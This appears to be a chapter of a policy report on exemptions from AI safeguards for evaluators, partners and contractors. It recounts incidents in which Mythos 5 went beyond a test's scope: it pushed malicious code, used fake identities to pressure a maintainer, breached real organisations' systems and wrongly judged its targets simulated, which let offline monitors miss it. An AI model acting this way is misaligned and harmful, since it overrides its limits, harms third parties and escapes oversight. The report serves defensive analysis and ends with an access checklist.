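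The two kinds of exemption should have different limits. An evaluator may need almost all safeguards switched off, but only in the field under test and only until the test ends. A partner may need its exemption for years, so it should cover no more than the partner's work requires. The three volunteers in the invented case need a model that will discuss biological weapons, but not one that will write attack code.

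### What the Glasswing partners received

For the Glasswing partners, Anthropic kept its general Usage Policy in force and its chemical and biological classifiers on, but replaced cyber blocking with monitoring. This was sensible because a bank scanning its own code, for example, would constantly trigger a cyber filter but has no need to ask about pathogens.

A developer that replaces blocking with monitoring will often find harm only after it has happened. Monitoring can still deter a partner's employees, who know that the developer can trace misuse to their account. It is unlikely to deter a model that takes a harmful shortcut without being told to, so a partner that runs the model as an autonomous agent needs monitoring that can stop the model before it does harm.

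The 30-day retention rule for Mythos models matters because monitoring after the fact also depends on records. Anthropic is preparing a system that would run its misuse checks on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure. Until that system is ready, some customers in its Cyber Verification Program who already had no-retention agreements with Anthropic can keep those agreements for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic could still check their exchanges as they happen, but it would have no stored copy to search if it learned of a problem a week later.

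### Fable and Mythos

In the next generation, Anthropic sold the same model to vetted users as Claude Mythos 5 and to the public as Claude Fable 5. Fable has broader blocking classifiers, according to rud.is (2026), a personal blog. Anthropic held back general release until those safeguards were ready.

The pairing continued with version 5.2, and for most work the two models should perform alike. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 74.6%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks in which Fable's safeguards intervened. It gives only Mythos's scores for cybersecurity and protein design, so its comparison doesn't show how much the safeguards reduce Fable's usefulness in the fields where they matter most.

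Whether Mythos is a separate deployment depends on why the question is asked. For reporting purposes, it is probably not a separate model under either California's substantial modification test or the European Commission's approach to versions from one pre-training run. But under Meta's definitions, a developer that sold one version to the public and gave another to vetted organisations would have made both a closed release and a limited deployment of a single model.

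For decisions about safeguards, it makes more sense to treat Mythos as a separate deployment. Its users, their purposes and its filters all differ from Fable's, so even if Fable's filters make it safe, Mythos may not be. Almost every large customer has slightly different settings, so treating each variation as a separate deployment could leave a developer with hundreds to assess. The developer can avoid this by treating an exemption as a separate deployment only if it removes a safeguard the developer relied on when it judged general release acceptable. Exempting a customer from the cyber classifiers removes such a safeguard, but raising its request limit usually doesn't.

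A model's name doesn't reliably show whether a user has an exemption. Security teams can also apply through the Cyber Verification Program for advanced cyber capabilities on Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, whose less restricted versions have no separate names. On one cybersecurity benchmark, Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 67.6%, while Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7%. A vetted customer using Opus may therefore have a more capable tool for attacks than one using an older Mythos model.

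### The British test of July 2026

AISI compared two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing how well a model can attack. It ran seven models a total of 122 times, asking them to find a protected piece of data. Mythos 5 had been available to vetted partners since June. AISI had the developers' cyber classifiers switched off, and it left internet access on so that the models could download tools and work under conditions like a human attacker's.

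On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 acted beyond the scope in nine of its 43 runs.

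In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public open-source project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used its accounts. AISI found no resulting harm, but wrote that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

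AISI had given the models internet access, so they didn't have to break out of anything. Errors in the task contributed to the behaviour, because some instructions wrongly led the model to believe that it could succeed only by going beyond the intended task. These errors are only part of the explanation, since Mythos 5 also went out of bounds in some runs where it had everything it needed.

In October, AISI published a closer study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which recreated the test in simulation and questioned the model about it. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers. They recommend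 that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model reasons that it is in a simulation.

### Who was responsible for the British test

AISI chose the network settings and ran the test without real-time monitoring for this behaviour. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. Anthropic trained the model and agreed to let a trusted tester use it without the cyber classifiers. Both therefore bear some responsibility, although AISI had more control over what the model could reach.

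Outside experts disagreed about how serious the mistake was. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, as saying "You just don't test without monitoring." Marius Hobbhahn of the evaluation group Apollo Research defended the experiment as "good science and reasonable practice", but he also thought purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start.

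Calling the work an evaluation weakened the safeguards more than the evaluation required. AISI needed the classifiers off to measure the models' full abilities. It also had a reason to allow downloads, but it could have limited the models to approved sites, and it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. The lack of live monitoring had no scientific purpose, because stopping a run only when the model leaves the agreed scope doesn't distort the results within that scope.

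AISI stressed that the public can't get models in the configurations it tested. This is less reassuring for Mythos 5 than for GPT-5.6 Sol. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* points out that Glasswing members also get Mythos 5 without the classifiers built into Fable 5. They were using it on real systems, and on 31 August Anthropic was still developing safety practices for them. A partner could have had the same problem during ordinary work.

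AISI now requires a justification for internet access, and AISI (2026) states that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) describes how AISI tested the model before its public release, with the cyber classifiers off and another AI system simulating the results of every action. Astra made unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5, but none of the attacks reached a real person. However, a model may behave differently if it realises that its surroundings are simulated.

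### Tests that were online by mistake

AISI's test was online by design, but in a separate set of cases Anthropic's models were online because of an error. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Anthropic added a fourth incident in September. An outside partner had built all the tests. The instructions stated that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

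Some incidents during AI model testing went undetected for months. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reports that two of the affected organisations had not detected the activity before Anthropic contacted them. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest of the three incidents had gone undetected for about three months, and that the company began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. A fourth incident happened in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August.

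The partner's environment was at fault, but Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the environment's configuration. It also admitted that its security work in the spring had missed outside evaluations "above all". Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of the records, and only afterwards.

Anthropic checked the three main incidents against Fable 5's cyber classifiers and found that the classifiers would have blocked all three. The evaluators had a good reason to switch the classifiers off, but nothing else was in place to stop the model from attacking third parties.

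Anthropic also tested its monitors. Its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour. Its newer offline monitors, which examine the model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the incident involving Mythos 5 because that reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. A monitor for an early-access programme should therefore check the model's actions and the systems it contacts, as well as its written reasoning.

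### Contractors on an internal setting

Anthropic uses contractors to rate its models' answers and try to provoke bad ones. In August it disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026 its biological-weapon classifiers had not run on any traffic through the platforms these contractors used. About 50,000 people had this access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, an account of the August Risk Report. Most of them could hold open-ended conversations with a model.

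The cause was a setting intended only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging of suspicious exchanges, so Anthropic could find them later only by going back to the raw transcripts. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but the checks many vendors used could not have stopped even the less sophisticated attackers that Anthropic's policy is meant to guard against.

Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to search the transcripts, which covered 133 million exchanges, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk. This conclusion is plausible, but it depends heavily on the automated search.

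Anthropic was mainly responsible, because it controlled the setting and had left the vetting to vendors. Its February Risk Report listed manual vetting of users exempt from its classifiers as one of its protections, but Anthropic had not vetted tens of thousands of the people who were exempt at that time. It later acknowledged that it had not considered these platforms as a source of risk in that report.

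Protection was lower in this case because the access was labelled "internal", not because it was labelled "evaluation". Anthropic argues that its employees add little to the biological threat because there are few of them. That argument fails when an internal setting covers 50,000 contractors.

The contractors were also helping to develop the models, so California's law would probably not treat their access as deployment. An access programme may still need strong safeguards even if it is exempt from public reporting.

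### Unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that a small group from a private online forum gained unauthorized access to the restricted Mythos Preview model on 7 April, the day it was announced, and had used it regularly since. Bloomberg's source said the group had not used it for cybersecurity. Anthropic was still investigating the claim when the article was published.

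Anthropic later confirmed unauthorised use of the model through a third party. According to The Next Web, the August Risk Report describes how a few contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work. They could do this for several weeks, including about two weeks when Mythos Preview was available without biological classifiers that could block requests. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip in April and contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody took the model's weights or reached customer data.

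The two accounts may describe the same event. Bloomberg published its story on 21 April, exactly two weeks after the announcement, which matches the period in the Risk Report. But the public accounts do not confirm this, and the forum group could have gained access another way.

The contractors were responsible for breaking the rules, but Anthropic was also responsible for leaving its most restricted model within their reach. The confirmed route ran through the vendors, so vetting Glasswing partners could not have prevented this access. The contractors, whose role was to help train models, reached Mythos Preview with fewer biological safeguards than the companies Anthropic had chosen to trust with it. A developer that wants to limit a model to selected partners has to secure every route to the model, including those it doesn't consider access programmes.

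### A check before approving access

The check below combines the practices that Anthropic has asked of outside cyber testers since August with lessons from the failures above. The person approving access should be able to do all of the following before the first account opens:

1. **Name the users** and the organisation that vetted them, and confirm that the vetting is strict enough for the safeguards they will be without.
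2. **Justify each missing safeguard** by naming the task that requires its removal, and set a date for restoring it.
3. **Test what the model can reach.** The default for a cyber test is an isolated environment that connects only to the model itself. If the test needs the internet, someone must be able to detect and stop a run that goes out of scope.
4. **Check the task and its instructions.** The task needs a solution within its scope. The instructions should tell the model not to use the internet, instead of asserting that it has no access, which may turn out to be false.
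5. **Assign live monitoring** to a person or system with the power to end a run, and confirm that the records are actually arriving.
6. **Protect the credentials** by keeping them outside the environment in which the model works, and close the accounts when the work ends.

The approver should repeat the check whenever a more capable model replaces the one in use, because AISI's settings predated the models capable enough to make them dangerous. Access for a partner's ordinary work needs the same check, but the model may need to reach live systems, which makes the monitoring more important.

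In the invented case, the volunteers' snapshot has no tools or internet access, so the developer can quickly answer the questions about the model's reach. Vetting the volunteers is harder. Three unpaid people will be asking about biological weapons, using a model that doesn't refuse requests, and each has so far only signed an agreement. The developer should check who they are and what they have worked on before opening their accounts, and should read their exchanges with the model during the test.
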